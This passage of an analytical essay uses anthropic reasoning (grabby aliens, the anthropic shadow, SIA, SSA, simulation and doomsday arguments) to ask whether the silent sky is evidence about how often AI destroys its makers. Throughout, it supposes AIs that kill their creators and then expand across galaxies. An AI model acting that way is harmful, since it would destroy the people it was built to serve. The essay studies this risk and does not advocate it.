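A rough calculation shows where the claim comes from. In the model, about one galaxy in a million produces an expanding civilisation. The Milky Way has about a thousand times as many stars as the average galaxy, so its chance of producing one is about one in a thousand. To expect even one quiet civilisation in our Galaxy's history, we therefore need about a thousand quiet civilisations for each expanding one. The paper's fuller calculation, which counts only civilisations that have already arisen, gives more than ten thousand. To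 expect one that is active in the Galaxy now, the ratio of quiet to expanding civilisations, R, must be more than ten million, even if quiet civilisations last a million years.

The arithmetic is sound, but it shows that quiet civilisations are rare only if we can rule out a very large R. When one of the authors ran a Twitter poll about humanity's chances, the median answer implied an R of about 2.5. If other civilisations had similar prospects, the expected number that have ever arisen in our Galaxy would be less than one in 4,000. But someone who believes in a severe late filter could accept the model, set R at a million and expect up to a hundred quiet civilisations in the Galaxy's past.

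That would suggest our chances of spreading are low. If AI had destroyed nearly all of those hundred civilisations, it would also mean that almost no destructive AI expands.

### What does being early or first tell us about AI?

If we are the first civilisation in the Galaxy, nobody else here has yet built an AI that could destroy them. The Galaxy would look empty whether d was 1% or 99%, so its emptiness is no evidence about d.

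Being first therefore explains the Galaxy's silence without making our own AI any safer. It also doesn't support the view that AI caused the silence. This holds whether we are first because life rarely begins, because intelligence rarely evolves, or because we were lucky.

Other galaxies might still provide evidence. If one civilisation has arisen for every hundred galaxies like ours, we are probably the first in ours, but a million such galaxies would have produced 10,000. If their AIs had often destroyed them and expanded, we might expect to see signs of it. Any reassurance from an empty sky therefore depends on distant galaxies, and on AIs whose effects we could see from here. The model of Hanson and colleagues weakens even this evidence, because expansion close enough to the speed of light could be widespread and the sky would still look empty to observers it had not yet reached.

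The model also doesn't depend on who is expanding. An AI that killed its makers and then filled a million galaxies would set the same deadline as a civilisation that survived and filled as many. The evidence behind the model helps estimate how many expansions there are and how fast they travel, but not whether they come from destructive AIs or surviving civilisations.

If we accept the deadline explanation, it could even count slightly against the reassuring argument. In the earlier worked example, x_AI is 0.5, x_S is 0.1, and d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Suppose that ten human-stage civilisations arise close enough for their expansion to set our deadline. The chance that at least one leads to an expansion is 75% if d is 0.1 and 99% if d is 0.9. Learning that such an expansion exists would therefore raise the probability that d is 0.9 from 50% to about 57%. If survivors expanded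 more often than destructive AIs, the same discovery would lower that probability.

Grabby Aliens, the website that presents the model, says that the fewer quiet civilisations there are for each expanding one, the higher our own chance of expanding must be. Optimists about the future tend to welcome a high chance, but that chance includes expansion by an AI that has replaced us.

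## Can survivors learn from not having been destroyed?

If an alien AI had dismantled the Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so someone could object that our survival is no evidence about such AIs. The objection doesn't apply to an AI's expansion that we could see from a distance while it was still on its way here. The amount of evidence the objection removes depends on how fast the expansion travels.

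### How much could we see before it arrived?

Suppose an AI started to spread a billion years ago at a fraction v of the speed of light, in a universe that isn't growing. We could see it by now if it started within a billion light years of us, and it would already have reached us if it started within v billion light years. The ratio of these two distances is v for any starting date, and volume grows as the cube of distance. So of all the expansions that have begun in our past light cone, a share v³ would already have reached us, and a share 1 − v³ would be visible but not yet here. Olson and Ord show that the same result holds in a growing universe if distances are measured in a way that allows for the growth.

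The chance that no expansion has reached us is then exp(−M·q·v³), and the chance that none is visible on its way is exp(−M·q·(1 − v³)). Multiplying the two gives exp(−M·q), the formula we have been using, so we have been counting both our survival and the empty sky as evidence. Anyone who accepts the objection has to drop the first factor, which replaces M with M·(1 − v³).

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which M is 10, x_AI is 0.5, x_S is 0.1, and d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. When we counted our survival as evidence, the probability that d is 0.9 fell from 50% to 4%.

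| Speed (share of light speed) | Already here | Visible, not yet here | Probability that d is 0.9, ignoring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 27.1% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 48% |

If expansion happens at half the speed of light, the objection hardly matters, but at 99% it removes nearly all of the evidence. The figures also assume that astronomers would have noticed every visible expansion, while Olson and Ord leave open what share existing data would have revealed. If the share were one in ten, the probability would fall only to 43%, even at half the speed of light.

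### Why are we here so late?

Many AIs could, it seems, easily go unseen if they expanded at nearly the speed of light. At 99% of light speed, our past light cone could contain 23 expansions and we would still have a 50% chance of seeing none on its way to us.

In a 2012 discussion of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the researcher Carl Shulman replied that fast expansion doesn't remove the puzzle, because if it were common, most civilisations that see an empty sky would have arisen earlier than ours, before so much of the universe had been overrun.

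We can put rough numbers on his answer. With 23 expansions expected at 99% of light speed, only about one place in five billion would still be free today. If expansions have been starting at a steady rate, the expected number in a past light cone grows roughly as the fourth power of time, because the volume grows as the cube of time and the period in which expansions could have started grows in proportion to time. A billion years ago, the free share of space would then have been about 330 times as large. Most Earth-like planets in the Milky Way are older than ours, so civilisations could probably have arisen in plenty of places by then, and it would be strange for ours to be among the few that arose later.

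Shulman's answer is much weaker against a small number of expansions. If half of the universe is occupied today, as in the model of Hanson and colleagues, the unoccupied share was only about 20% larger a billion years ago, so it is unsurprising that we appeared as late as we did. Fast expansion could therefore hide a few AIs from us, but our late arrival is good evidence against there being many.

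A forum post called *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* considers an AI that could fill the universe faster than light, so that nobody would see it before it arrived. The post infers that we should expect to be the first civilisation anywhere, or very nearly. It acknowledges that travel faster than light may be impossible. It also acknowledges that in an extremely large universe, only an implausibly strong filter could make the first civilisation arise as late as we did, which is the most extreme form of Shulman's problem.

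### What the Earth's formation date can tell us

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already used lateness in this way. They wanted to know how often natural disasters sterilise planets, partly because some people feared that particle accelerators might set one off. Their list of dangers included a "hostile space-colonizing robot race". They pointed out that life's survival here for nearly four billion years doesn't show that such disasters are rare, because even if a typical neighbourhood were sterilised every 10,000 years, any observers would live in one of the few that had escaped.

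Survivors can look beyond Earth for evidence about some dangers. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, for example, and we would still be here if Neptune had. Destruction spreading more slowly than light would show up as dark spheres in the sky. The hardest case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, because it would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it killed them.

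To deal with vacuum decay, they assumed that disasters strike any region at a constant average rate of one every τ years, so the chance of escaping for a time t is exp(−t/τ). Suppose that half of all habitable planets formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the other half at 9 billion years, and that observers take equally long to evolve on both. If τ is 1 billion years, the early planets are e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to have observers, so fewer than 2% of observers live on late ones. If τ is 10 billion years, 40% do. Finding yourself on a late planet is therefore evidence that disasters are rare. The calculation doesn't require knowing how long observers take to evolve, because that time cancels out.

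The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this date and a model of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 95% confidence that τ is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion. If the 1.1-billion-year bound applies to arriving AIs, the chance that one reaches us in the next century is below about one in ten million.

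Whether it applies is doubtful. The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent, 2005) that the calculation works only for disasters that also prevent planets from forming. If disasters strike only existing planets, as asteroids do, then a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it formed, and the Earth's formation date is no evidence of how often such disasters happen. Kent applied this to the robots too, since they would be more likely to colonise existing planets than to wait aeons where one might form.

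His objection is right about an AI that passes through, kills whatever it finds and moves on. But an AI that permanently occupied a region and used its matter would also prevent later civilisations from arising there, as the model of Hanson and colleagues assumes, so the formation date is relevant for that kind of AI. Tegmark and Bostrom's assumption of a constant rate is then too cautious, because the volume from which an AI could have reached us keeps growing. They mention a stricter version of their argument for vacuum decay, in which the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/τ)⁴).

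Even where the bound applies, it is little evidence about whether AI usually destroys its makers. A rate of one arrival every 2.5 billion years is negligible over the next century, but over the age of the universe the expected number of arrivals at a typical place would be five or six, and only about one place in 250 would have had none. In the worked example, a d of 0.9 gives at most 4.6 expected arrivals, so the 95% bound doesn't exclude it.

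### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the same selection effect distorts estimates of disasters that only sometimes kill everybody. Suppose 1,000 planets each have an even chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given million years, and observers survive one eruption in ten. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, and observers survive on 50 of the 500 that do. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have observers, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their geological record, so an estimate based on those records would understate the true chance of one in two by a factor of 5.5.

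Ćirković and colleagues call the disasters missing from survivors' records the anthropic shadow. Deadlier disasters leave a larger gap, and they conclude that the historical record gives no basis for confidence about events certain to kill everyone. They expect the effect to matter for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares, to the extent that our estimates rely on records from the Earth. We could never discover that a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit the Earth within the last million years. Evidence from elsewhere, such as craters on the Moon, is much less biased, although most lunar craters are hard to date.

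### Do survivors really underestimate the danger?

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that they don't. We can use the factor of 5.5 to predict what records survivors will find if we already know the chance of an eruption. But survivors know the record and want to infer the chance.

Suppose Jack's planet has survived eleven periods, with one eruption in that time. He knows that only one eruption in ten is survivable, but not whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in eleven.

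- If the chance is one in two, life had about one chance in 700 of lasting this long. If it is one in eleven, the probability was 39%. Survival alone therefore favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1.
- Among planets that survive, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is one in two.

Together, these favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1. Jack would have got the same odds if he had ignored the danger and treated the eruptions like heads in a series of coin tosses, because the one-in-ten chance of surviving his single eruption is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out. According to Thomas, people who believe in the shadow notice the second effect but neglect the first.

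To show that it doesn't matter whether Jack could have observed a fatal eruption, Thomas imagines Jill, who studies the Earth's record from a perfectly safe Mars. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so there is no shadow for her, and she can use the record in the ordinary way. Jack knows everything she knows about the eruptions. He differs only in knowing that he is Jack rather than Jill, which doesn't seem to be evidence about volcanoes.

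Thomas applies the same criticism to Tegmark and Bostrom, who took the evolution of observers as given and considered only what the Earth's late formation adds. If we also count the absence of any disaster here in 13.7 billion years as evidence, the 95% bound on τ rises from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. His approach could also avoid Kent's objection, because even if disasters threaten only existing planets, the Earth's 4.5 billion years of survival still give a bound of about 1.5 billion years.

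Eli Rose (2024), in a forum post also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, found the paper persuasive. In the comments, Trammell tested its argument with a case in which the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10, and the world lasts at most two years. Under both SIA and SSA, anyone alive in the second year should lower their probability that the risk is 1/2 from 50% to 36%. Lukas Finnveden replied that the two rules give different answers if there are two planets. SIA still gives 36%, but SSA gives 38.5%, so under SSA survival is slightly weaker evidence that the risk is low.

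The gap could become much larger with many planets and a narrower reference class. Suppose you compare yourself only with observers who have reached the same stage, and there are enough planets that some will almost certainly survive at either level of risk. Then someone was always going to be in your position, and your survival is practically no evidence about the risk. The writer Scott Alexander concluded from the discussion that the shadow might still exist for people willing to accept odd reference classes. Trammell and Finnveden thought this was too much to accept, and Trammell doubted that anyone had ever argued for such a rule.

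Thomas seems right that a danger needs no special correction just because it is fatal. But I am less ready than Trammell to dismiss the case with many planets. Brewer and colleagues reasoned in much the same way about the origin of life. They found that our existence is weak evidence about how easily life begins, because somebody would probably exist anyway.

Trammell pointed out that a long record of survival can show that our own planet is safe without showing that others are. But AIs would arrive at much the same rate everywhere, so our planet would be about as safe from them as any other. Under SIA, our survival is evidence that such arrivals are rare, but under SSA with a narrow reference class it may be almost no evidence, in which case the figures in the table above are the right ones to use.

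### Why this says so little about AI built on Earth

Billions of years without the arrival of an AI from elsewhere can tell us about the risk of one arriving, but not about the risk from an AI built here, because that history includes no such AI. In the same way, forty years without a burglary can't tell us whether a boiler we plan to install tomorrow is safe, even if it tells us something about the local burglars. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bounds don't generally cover disasters that new technology makes possible. Ćirković and colleagues put AI in this group, and note that deep history is seldom much help with it.

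Particle accelerators are an exception because cosmic rays constantly produce the same kind of collisions in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom took natural collisions to be at least a thousand times as likely as accelerators to cause a disaster. They divided their rate of one naturally caused disaster per billion years by a thousand, which gave a yearly risk from accelerators of at most one in a trillion. Kent replied that on cautious assumptions the factor might be only ten.

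The nearest equivalent for AI would be other civilisations that built their own. But we don't know how many there were, and we would learn their fate only if something had expanded from their planets. Our survival can therefore limit d only through the product d·x_AI, which, as we found earlier, can be at most about 3/M if an empty sky is to have at least a 5% chance. If we don't count our survival as evidence, that limit becomes 3/(M·(1 − v³)). For AIs that travel at 99% of light speed, it is about 100/M, so d could take any value even if there were a hundred human-stage civilisations.

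## Does our existence show that civilisations are common?

The main objection to the reassuring argument is that life may begin so rarely that we should expect an empty sky whatever AI does. Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours worlds with more observers like us, can reply that our existence is strong evidence against such rarity. If one planet in ten produces observers, there are 10^21 times as many of them as if one planet in 10^22 does, so SIA favours the first possibility by 10^21 to 1. Brewer and colleagues, who treated our existence only as evidence that somebody exists somewhere, put the same odds at 1.6 to 1.

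The gap comes from different ways of treating the Earth as evidence. If astronomers picked a planet at random and found a civilisation on it, they would have strong evidence that civilisations are common. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, points out that a follower of SIA treats our existence the same way, as if we had noticed life on one specific planet. Brewer and colleagues instead treat the Earth as a planet that was bound to be inhabited, because we are the ones looking.

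If SIA is right, we can nearly rule out worlds in which life is astronomically rare. The silence then becomes informative again and needs an explanation. If the early steps are easy, that explanation must lie in what happens to civilisations after they reach our stage.

### The filter moves into our future

Grace (2010) illustrated this in *SIA doomsday* with a diagram of three possible worlds, which Hanson described in his post *Very Bad News*. Each world has three planets. If the filter comes before life or before intelligence, only one of the three planets reaches our stage. If it comes just before space colonisation, all three do. Three of the five places where we might find ourselves are therefore in the world with the late filter. If the worlds were equally likely to begin with, SIA raises the probability of a late filter from one third to three fifths.

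With realistic numbers the shift is far larger. Mark Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post based on interviews with Carl Shulman, uses a filter with two stages. Let p_develops be the chance that a star produces a civilisation at our stage, and p_expands the chance that such a civilisation goes on to spread between galaxies. Suppose the empty sky tells us that

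p_develops × p_expands = 10^−10,

and that p_develops has a log-uniform prior between 10^−10 and 1. Each of the ten orders of magnitude then starts with a probability of 10%. Under SIA, each gets ten times as much weight as the one below it, so 90% of the probability ends up on values of p_develops between 0.1 and 1. For those values, p_expands is at most one in a billion. Averaged over all the possibilities, our own chance of expanding falls from about 4% to about one in 430 million.

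SIA can overturn a very confident opinion. Suppose the whole filter lets through one candidate in 10^22. You think there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that half of it, a factor of 10^11, lies ahead of us, and that otherwise at most a factor of ten does. If half lies ahead, about 10^10 times as many civilisations reach our stage, so SIA raises the odds of that case by the same factor, to about ten to one. You should now be about 90% confident that half of the filter lies ahead. Xu's post includes a similar case.

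Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks an older "doomsday argument", which infers from our place in a growing population that humanity will probably end soon. He now wrote that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and was much more eager to improve our refuges. Grace later argued in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* that SIA strengthens the older argument if we are unsure how many creatures exist both at our stage and at later stages.

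A filter ahead of us need not kill anyone. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson calculated that if even 10% of the filter lies ahead, measured in orders of magnitude, we have less than a 1% chance of starting a wave of colonisation. (If the whole filter is 22 orders of magnitude, a tenth of it is a factor of about 160.) But he allowed that we might survive and forever prevent anyone from leaving to colonise space.

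Suppose there are four planets, and an early filter leaves life on one of them while a late filter leaves life on all four. Earth has a one in four chance of having life with the early filter and is certain to have it with the late one. Our existence therefore favours the late filter by 4 to 1, even though we could only have lived here. In *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, the writer Brian Tomasik objected that SIA gives no reason to favour a crowded world, because however many aliens there are, only one planet within any reasonable distance could match everything we know about ours, from its mass to its history. He later withdrew the objection because it compared only worlds that already contained us.

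SIA favours any theory in which many civilisations like ours see an empty sky, and a late filter is only one such theory. Finnveden mentions the possibility that gamma-ray bursts held life back everywhere until recently. Many civilisations could then be arising now, with none old enough to have reached us. He thinks such a sudden change across different types of galaxies is unlikely, and guesses that SIA would favour a theory of this kind by a factor of ten or a hundred, far less than the factors of billions possible for a late filter. Ivliev's quiet probes, which leave inhabited planets alone, could gain as much from SIA as a late filter does. Bailey's AI that kills young rivals across the Galaxy gains much less, because it leaves few civilisations like ours.

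### How Olson and Ord get their result

Olson and Ord apply SIA to civilisations that spread between galaxies at a constant speed. Their model has three unknowns: the rate γ at which human-stage civilisations arise in unoccupied space, the probability q that one of them leads to expansion, and the speed v of that expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. P(q) and P(v) are whatever prior probabilities you assign to q and v. The derivation has six steps.

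1. Give γ a log-uniform prior, which has a density proportional to 1/γ. Olson and Ord think every order of magnitude from 10^10 down to 10^−100 is about equally plausible, measured in civilisations per billion years in a cube a billion light years across.
2. Work out how much space is still free today. Expansions begin at random, and each fills a volume proportional to v³, so the free share is exp(−γ·q·v³·s). Here s is a fixed number that depends on when planets formed and how the universe has grown.
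3. Count the observers like us. They belong to human-stage civilisations arising now in free space, so their number is proportional to γ·exp(−γ·q·v³·s).
4. Apply SIA by multiplying the prior by that number. The γ cancels the 1/γ, which leaves exp(−γ·q·v³·s).
5. Add this up over all values of γ. The area under the curve exp(−k·γ) from zero upwards is 1/k, so the total is 1/(q·v³·s).
6. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. Since s is the same for every q and v, it drops out.

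P(q) therefore becomes proportional to P(q)/q, and P(v) becomes proportional to P(v)/v³. For instance, if you began with even odds on a q of 0.01 and a q of 0.5, the lower value is now fifty times as likely as the higher one, and its probability is 98%. If few civilisations expand, or if they expand slowly, many can arise before the universe fills up, so there are more observers like us.

The effect on speed is stronger because speed is cubed. Olson and Ord imagine somebody who hears two equally convincing lectures, one on the insurmountable difficulties of very fast spaceflight and one on the vast powers of a mature civilisation. She leaves with even odds on a top speed of 0.1 or 0.9 times the speed of light. SIA multiplies the weight of the slow speed by 1/0.1³, or 1,000, and that of the fast speed by 1/0.9³, or about 1.4, so she should be 99.9% sure that expansion is slow.

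A search of the sky can undo this. If astronomers would have noticed a fraction f of the expansions whose light has reached us, and they find none, the divisor changes from v³ to v³ + f(1 − v³). If the search is perfect, f is 1 and the divisor is 1 for every speed, so the listener is back at 50%. If f is 0.1, she should still be about 88% sure of the slow speed.

No such search changes the estimate of q, whether it finds expansions or not. Under SIA with this prior, a low q comes with a correspondingly high number of civilisations, M, and the result of a survey of expansions depends only on the product of the two. After a perfect but empty search, the probability of each value of M is proportional to exp(−M·q), which gives M an average of 1/q. We should therefore have expected about one expansion in the region we can survey, whatever q is. That means about two civilisations if half of them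 lead to expansion, and about a billion if one in a billion does.

Finnveden reaches a similar conclusion by counting planets. He estimates that about 1.7 × 10^16 Earth-like planets formed early enough and close enough for an expansion from them to have reached us. After he applies SIA and accounts for the fact that no expansion has reached us, his median estimate of the chance that such a planet produces one is 3.9 × 10^−17. Multiplying the two gives about 0.7 expected arrivals, which is consistent with one given the difference between a median and an average. He also simulated the future, excluding cases in which fewer than one civilisation in 10,000 expands. On average, other civilisations had taken 95% of the space our probes could reach before the probes got there.

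So SIA implies that expansions are about as common as is consistent with an empty sky. Human-stage civilisations are more common than expansions by a factor of 1/q, which could be two or a trillion.

### What this does to the argument about AI

In the earlier worked example, x_AI was 0.5, x_S was 0.1, and d was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. When we also gave even odds to M = 10 and M = one in a million, the silence lowered the probability that d is 0.9 only from 50% to 45%. Under SIA, a world with M = 10 counts ten million times as much as one with M = one in a million, so the second possibility has almost no effect on the result. The probability that d is 0.9 then falls to about 4%, as it did when we were certain that M was 10.

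The two values of M were chosen for convenience, and the log-uniform prior gives a more realistic answer. Without SIA, it left the probability that d is 0.9 at 49.6%. With SIA, each value of d gets a weight of 1/q. That is 1/0.14, or 7.1, if d is 0.1, and 1/0.46, or 2.2, if d is 0.9, so the probability of the higher value is

2.2/(2.2 + 7.1) ≈ 23%.

The risk to a typical civilisation falls from 50% to about 29%, a much smaller reduction than if we were certain that M = 10.

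If we swap the two chances of expansion, so that survivors expand half the time and destructive AIs one time in ten, a d of 0.9 now gives the lower q. The probability that d is 0.9 rises to about 77%.

These figures don't depend on the speed of expansion, as long as it is the same for everyone. They also don't depend on whether we count our survival as evidence or on how many expansions astronomers would have noticed, because neither changes the factor of 1/q under this prior. Without SIA, and with M fixed at 10, ignoring our survival made the silence almost useless as evidence about AIs that travel at 99% of light speed.

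In the original version, the average value of q falls from 0.30 to 0.21. SIA therefore makes us both more pessimistic about expansion and less worried about AI. These results are consistent because an AI that destroys its makers and then fills a galaxy takes up room that other observers could have used. Even if the filter lies ahead, AI is not necessarily a leading candidate, because SIA counts against any candidate that expands.

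SIA also raises our estimates of other risks. When Olson and Ord split q into several independent chances, SIA divides the prior for each chance by the value of that chance. Suppose the chance of surviving engineered plagues is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. SIA makes 0.1 nine times as likely as 0.9, which raises its probability from 50% to 90%. SIA makes us similarly pessimistic about AI only if x_AI is smaller than x_S.

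The next table shows what happens to the same 50% starting probability if we are less sure who can expand. It uses the log-uniform prior with an upper limit of a million on M.

| Assumption about visible expansion | Probability that d is 0.9, under SIA |
|---|---|
| Destructive AIs 0.5, others 0.1 | 23% |
| Destructive AIs 0.1, others 0.5 | 77% |
| Destructive AIs equally likely to be 0.5 or 0, others 0.1 | 85% |
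| As in the first row, but with a 1% chance that nobody can expand | 50% |

In the third row, SIA greatly raises the probability of the case where AI destroys nearly everyone and then does not spread into space, because that case allows the most observers. Without SIA and with M at 10, the same uncertainty about x_AI raised the probability only to 58%.

The last row is the more serious problem for using SIA to rescue the reassuring argument. If physics or engineering made visible expansion impossible, the sky would look empty even with a million civilisations in our past light cone. SIA favours that possibility so heavily that a prior probability of 1% becomes near certainty, and if nobody can expand, the empty sky is no evidence about d. The fall to 23% therefore requires almost complete confidence that visible expansion is possible. Armstrong and Sandberg made a good case that it is, but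 few people would put the chance that they are wrong below one in a million.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment of Bostrom's, which Xu retells. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the theory of everything to two candidates that look equally likely. One implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. She is already a trillion times as confident in the second theory, because it implies a trillion times as many observers.

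SIA implies this, though most people find it absurd, and its answer to the problem of abiogenesis has the same form. Finnveden compares hypotheses on which civilisations arise on average once per 10^10, 10^20 or 10^30 stars. The observable universe has about 10^22 stars, so the first hypothesis predicts a trillion civilisations, and the empty sky almost rules it out if intergalactic travel is possible. The empty sky is much weaker evidence for choosing between the other two, but SIA favours one in 10^20 over one in 10^30 by ten billion to one. Suppose chemists then found evidence that favoured the rarer figure by a million to one. Someone who accepts SIA would still be 10,000 to 1 confident that this evidence was misleading, despite having no chemical evidence of their own.

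*Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a critical assessment of SIA, calls the presumptuous philosopher a serious problem for SIA and finds no compelling reason to accept it except that it cancels the older doomsday argument. The paper also argues that SIA can't make up for our ignorance of the physical conditions that observers need, which it would have to do to show from our existence that civilisations are common.

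Defenders argue that the reasoning is sound when applied to a planet chosen in advance. If we found life on such a planet, everybody would take it as strong evidence that life is common, and would be right to hold that view against a fair amount of chemical evidence to the contrary. The disagreement is about whether our own case is similar. Tomasik's example gives odds of 4 to 1 only if we treat the Earth as one particular planet that might have been lifeless. A critic can reply that whichever planet had life, its inhabitants would have called it home and been just as impressed that it had life. Neither side has a decisive argument, and it seems unwise to let such a contested rule shift the odds on a question in chemistry by a factor of ten billion.

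Someone undecided about SIA could give it a 50% chance of being the right rule and otherwise use the log-uniform prior without it. The probability that d is 0.9 is then about 36%, assuming that visible expansion is certainly possible.

Rejecting SIA may not remove the pessimism either. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, compared three popular rules for reasoning from our own existence and concluded that all three should raise our estimate of extinction risk. The self-sampling assumption, however, gives different results in some cases.

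### What if the universe is infinite?

Under SIA, we multiply each hypothesis's probability by the number of observers it implies. In an infinite universe that number may be infinite however rare life is, since even one inhabited planet in 10^100 would mean infinitely many inhabited planets. Taken literally, SIA would make us certain that the universe is infinite, because any finite universe would contain infinitely fewer observers. It would then give us no evidence about how common civilisations are.

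Finnveden says he knows of no rule of this kind that works well in infinite worlds, with one possible exception. He applies the conclusions from very large finite worlds to infinite ones and hopes that philosophers will find a better justification. Olson and Ord instead count observers per unit of volume, which can differ even between infinite populations. Suppose two hotels each have infinitely many rooms and guests, but one is full and the other has a guest in every millionth room. A given room is much more likely to be occupied in the first hotel.

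Counting observers by density rescues the argument about the filter and makes the presumptuous philosopher problem less severe. If the second theory only adds space with the same density of observers, it gains no support, and the physicists still need their experiment to decide between the theories. The conflict with the chemists remains, because the two hypotheses about abiogenesis predict different densities. A sceptic about SIA will also point out that asking about a given room amounts to treating the Earth as a planet picked in advance, so counting by density assumes the point in dispute.

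### Simulated observers

All of these calculations assume that observers like us live on real planets. Xu argues that SIA itself gives us overwhelming reason to doubt this. A civilisation that spread between galaxies might have the computing power to simulate enormous numbers of people who seem to live on an early Earth. According to Bostrom's simulation argument, at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can run such simulations, those that can run them almost never do, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

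SIA counts heavily against the first two possibilities, because they leave so few observers. Suppose that, per galaxy, an expanding civilisation would simulate a trillion times as many people in our apparent situation as a crowd of doomed planets would support. Other things being equal, SIA then favours expansion with simulations over Grace's crowded but doomed universe by a trillion to one. Even if there were only one chance in a million that simulations on this scale are feasible and the people in them would be conscious, the odds would still be about a million to one in favour of expansion with simulations.

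This removes the reason to favour a low q. Simulated observers are most numerous when expanding civilisations fill nearly all the available space, which requires only about one expanding civilisation in each region that a civilisation could reach. It makes little difference whether these arise from many civilisations with a small q or a few with a large q. Xu concludes that under SIA we should believe we are in a simulation, and that SIA has no strong implications about late filters in the world outside it. Neither he nor Shulman endorses SIA, and both prefer an approach based on decisions. Their objection is about consistency, since anyone who accepts the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning as far as a late filter has no obvious reason to reject the further conclusion that we are in a simulation.

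A commenter on Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a later study of expanding civilisations, replies that this is little comfort. If we are in a simulation, it is probably a short-lived one, and our future ends when it does. If we are not, we should ignore simulated people and compare worlds only by their real civilisations. This brings back the factor of 1/q and therefore Grace's conclusion.

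The reply seems correct, but it divides "doom" into several different outcomes. Cook suggested distinguishing a simulation being switched off from an AI turning the real Earth into paperclips. The commenter agreed, added a third case in which intelligence never leaves the Earth, and noted that a paperclip-making AI would probably expand. SIA predicts that a real civilisation will fail to expand, and an AI of that kind would not cause that failure.

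The simulation objection weakens the reassuring argument more than Grace's. Finnveden expects most simulations to use a fake sky, because it would take much less computation than simulating real galaxies, and because whoever ran one might prefer to watch a civilisation develop without interference. An empty sky inside such a simulation is not evidence about what AIs do to their makers. So anyone who uses SIA to argue that the silence is informative has to set aside the possibility that SIA makes most likely, which is that we are simulated. They can do this openly by asking only about the case in which we are not simulated, but the 23% figure then applies only to that case.

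### What would count as a test?

Olson and Ord think we could test their prediction about speed fairly soon. They point to Breakthrough Starshot, which aimed to send very light probes to a nearby star at a fifth of the speed of light. If SIA is the right rule, they expect such projects to meet unforeseen difficulties, because the practical speed limit for any civilisation should be surprisingly low. If high speeds looked more and more practical as technology improved, something would be wrong with SIA or with their model of the universe. Their prediction of greater existential risk would then also lose its support, because it follows from the same reasoning.

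Success would be much more informative than failure. Suppose you give the project a 10% chance of working if SIA is wrong and a 1% chance if it is right. Success would favour the view that SIA is wrong by 10 to 1, while failure would favour SIA by only 1.1 to 1, since ambitious space projects usually fail for ordinary reasons. Even success would not settle the question, because a tiny probe that flies past a star has a much easier task than one that must cross between galaxies, stop and build copies of itself.

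The prediction also gets weaker as astronomers search more of the sky. If existing observations would already have revealed half of the visible expansions, the listener who began with even odds should be only about 63% sure of the slow speed, and a fast spacecraft would count little against the prediction. If a search found an expansion, we could tell its speed directly from its shape on the sky, but we would learn nothing new about q.

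The start of our own expansion, which Olson and Ord call "E-Day", is the observation that would change our estimate of q. We reach it with probability q, so seeing it happen multiplies the weight of each value of q by that value, which exactly cancels the division that SIA introduced. They note that this evidence would come too late to guide us through the period before E-Day. It would also give the same information about q if an AI had replaced our descendants and was expanding instead of them.

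## What follows if we are typical observers?

The self-sampling assumption (SSA), the main rival to SIA, favours worlds in which a large share of our reference class is in a position like ours, however many observers there are in total. Pereira (2017) gives an example in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*. Everyone carries one of two variants of a gene that slightly changes how they see colours, and 95% of people have the same variant. If you learn which variant you have, but not which is more common, you should be 95% sure that yours is the common one.

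Hardly anyone would object to this, because everybody in the example exists. SSA becomes controversial when the reference class includes people who may never be born.

### The Doomsday Argument

Brandon Carter, who proposed the hard-steps model, also devised the Doomsday Argument, and the philosopher John Leslie became its strongest defender. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) puts the number of humans born so far at 109 billion. Suppose you think the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random human has one chance in 200 billion of being the 109-billionth if the total is small, and one in 200 trillion if it is large. Your place in the birth order therefore favours the small total by 1,000 to 1. Even if you had started out 99% sure of the large total, you should now be about 91% sure of the small one.

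If we start from a log-uniform prior on the total number of humans who will ever live, the chance that the total reaches some large number N is about 109 billion, the number born so far, divided by N. The chance that it reaches a trillion is therefore about 10%. A society that filled the Galaxy might have 10^20 members at any one time, and the chance of a total that large is about one in a billion.

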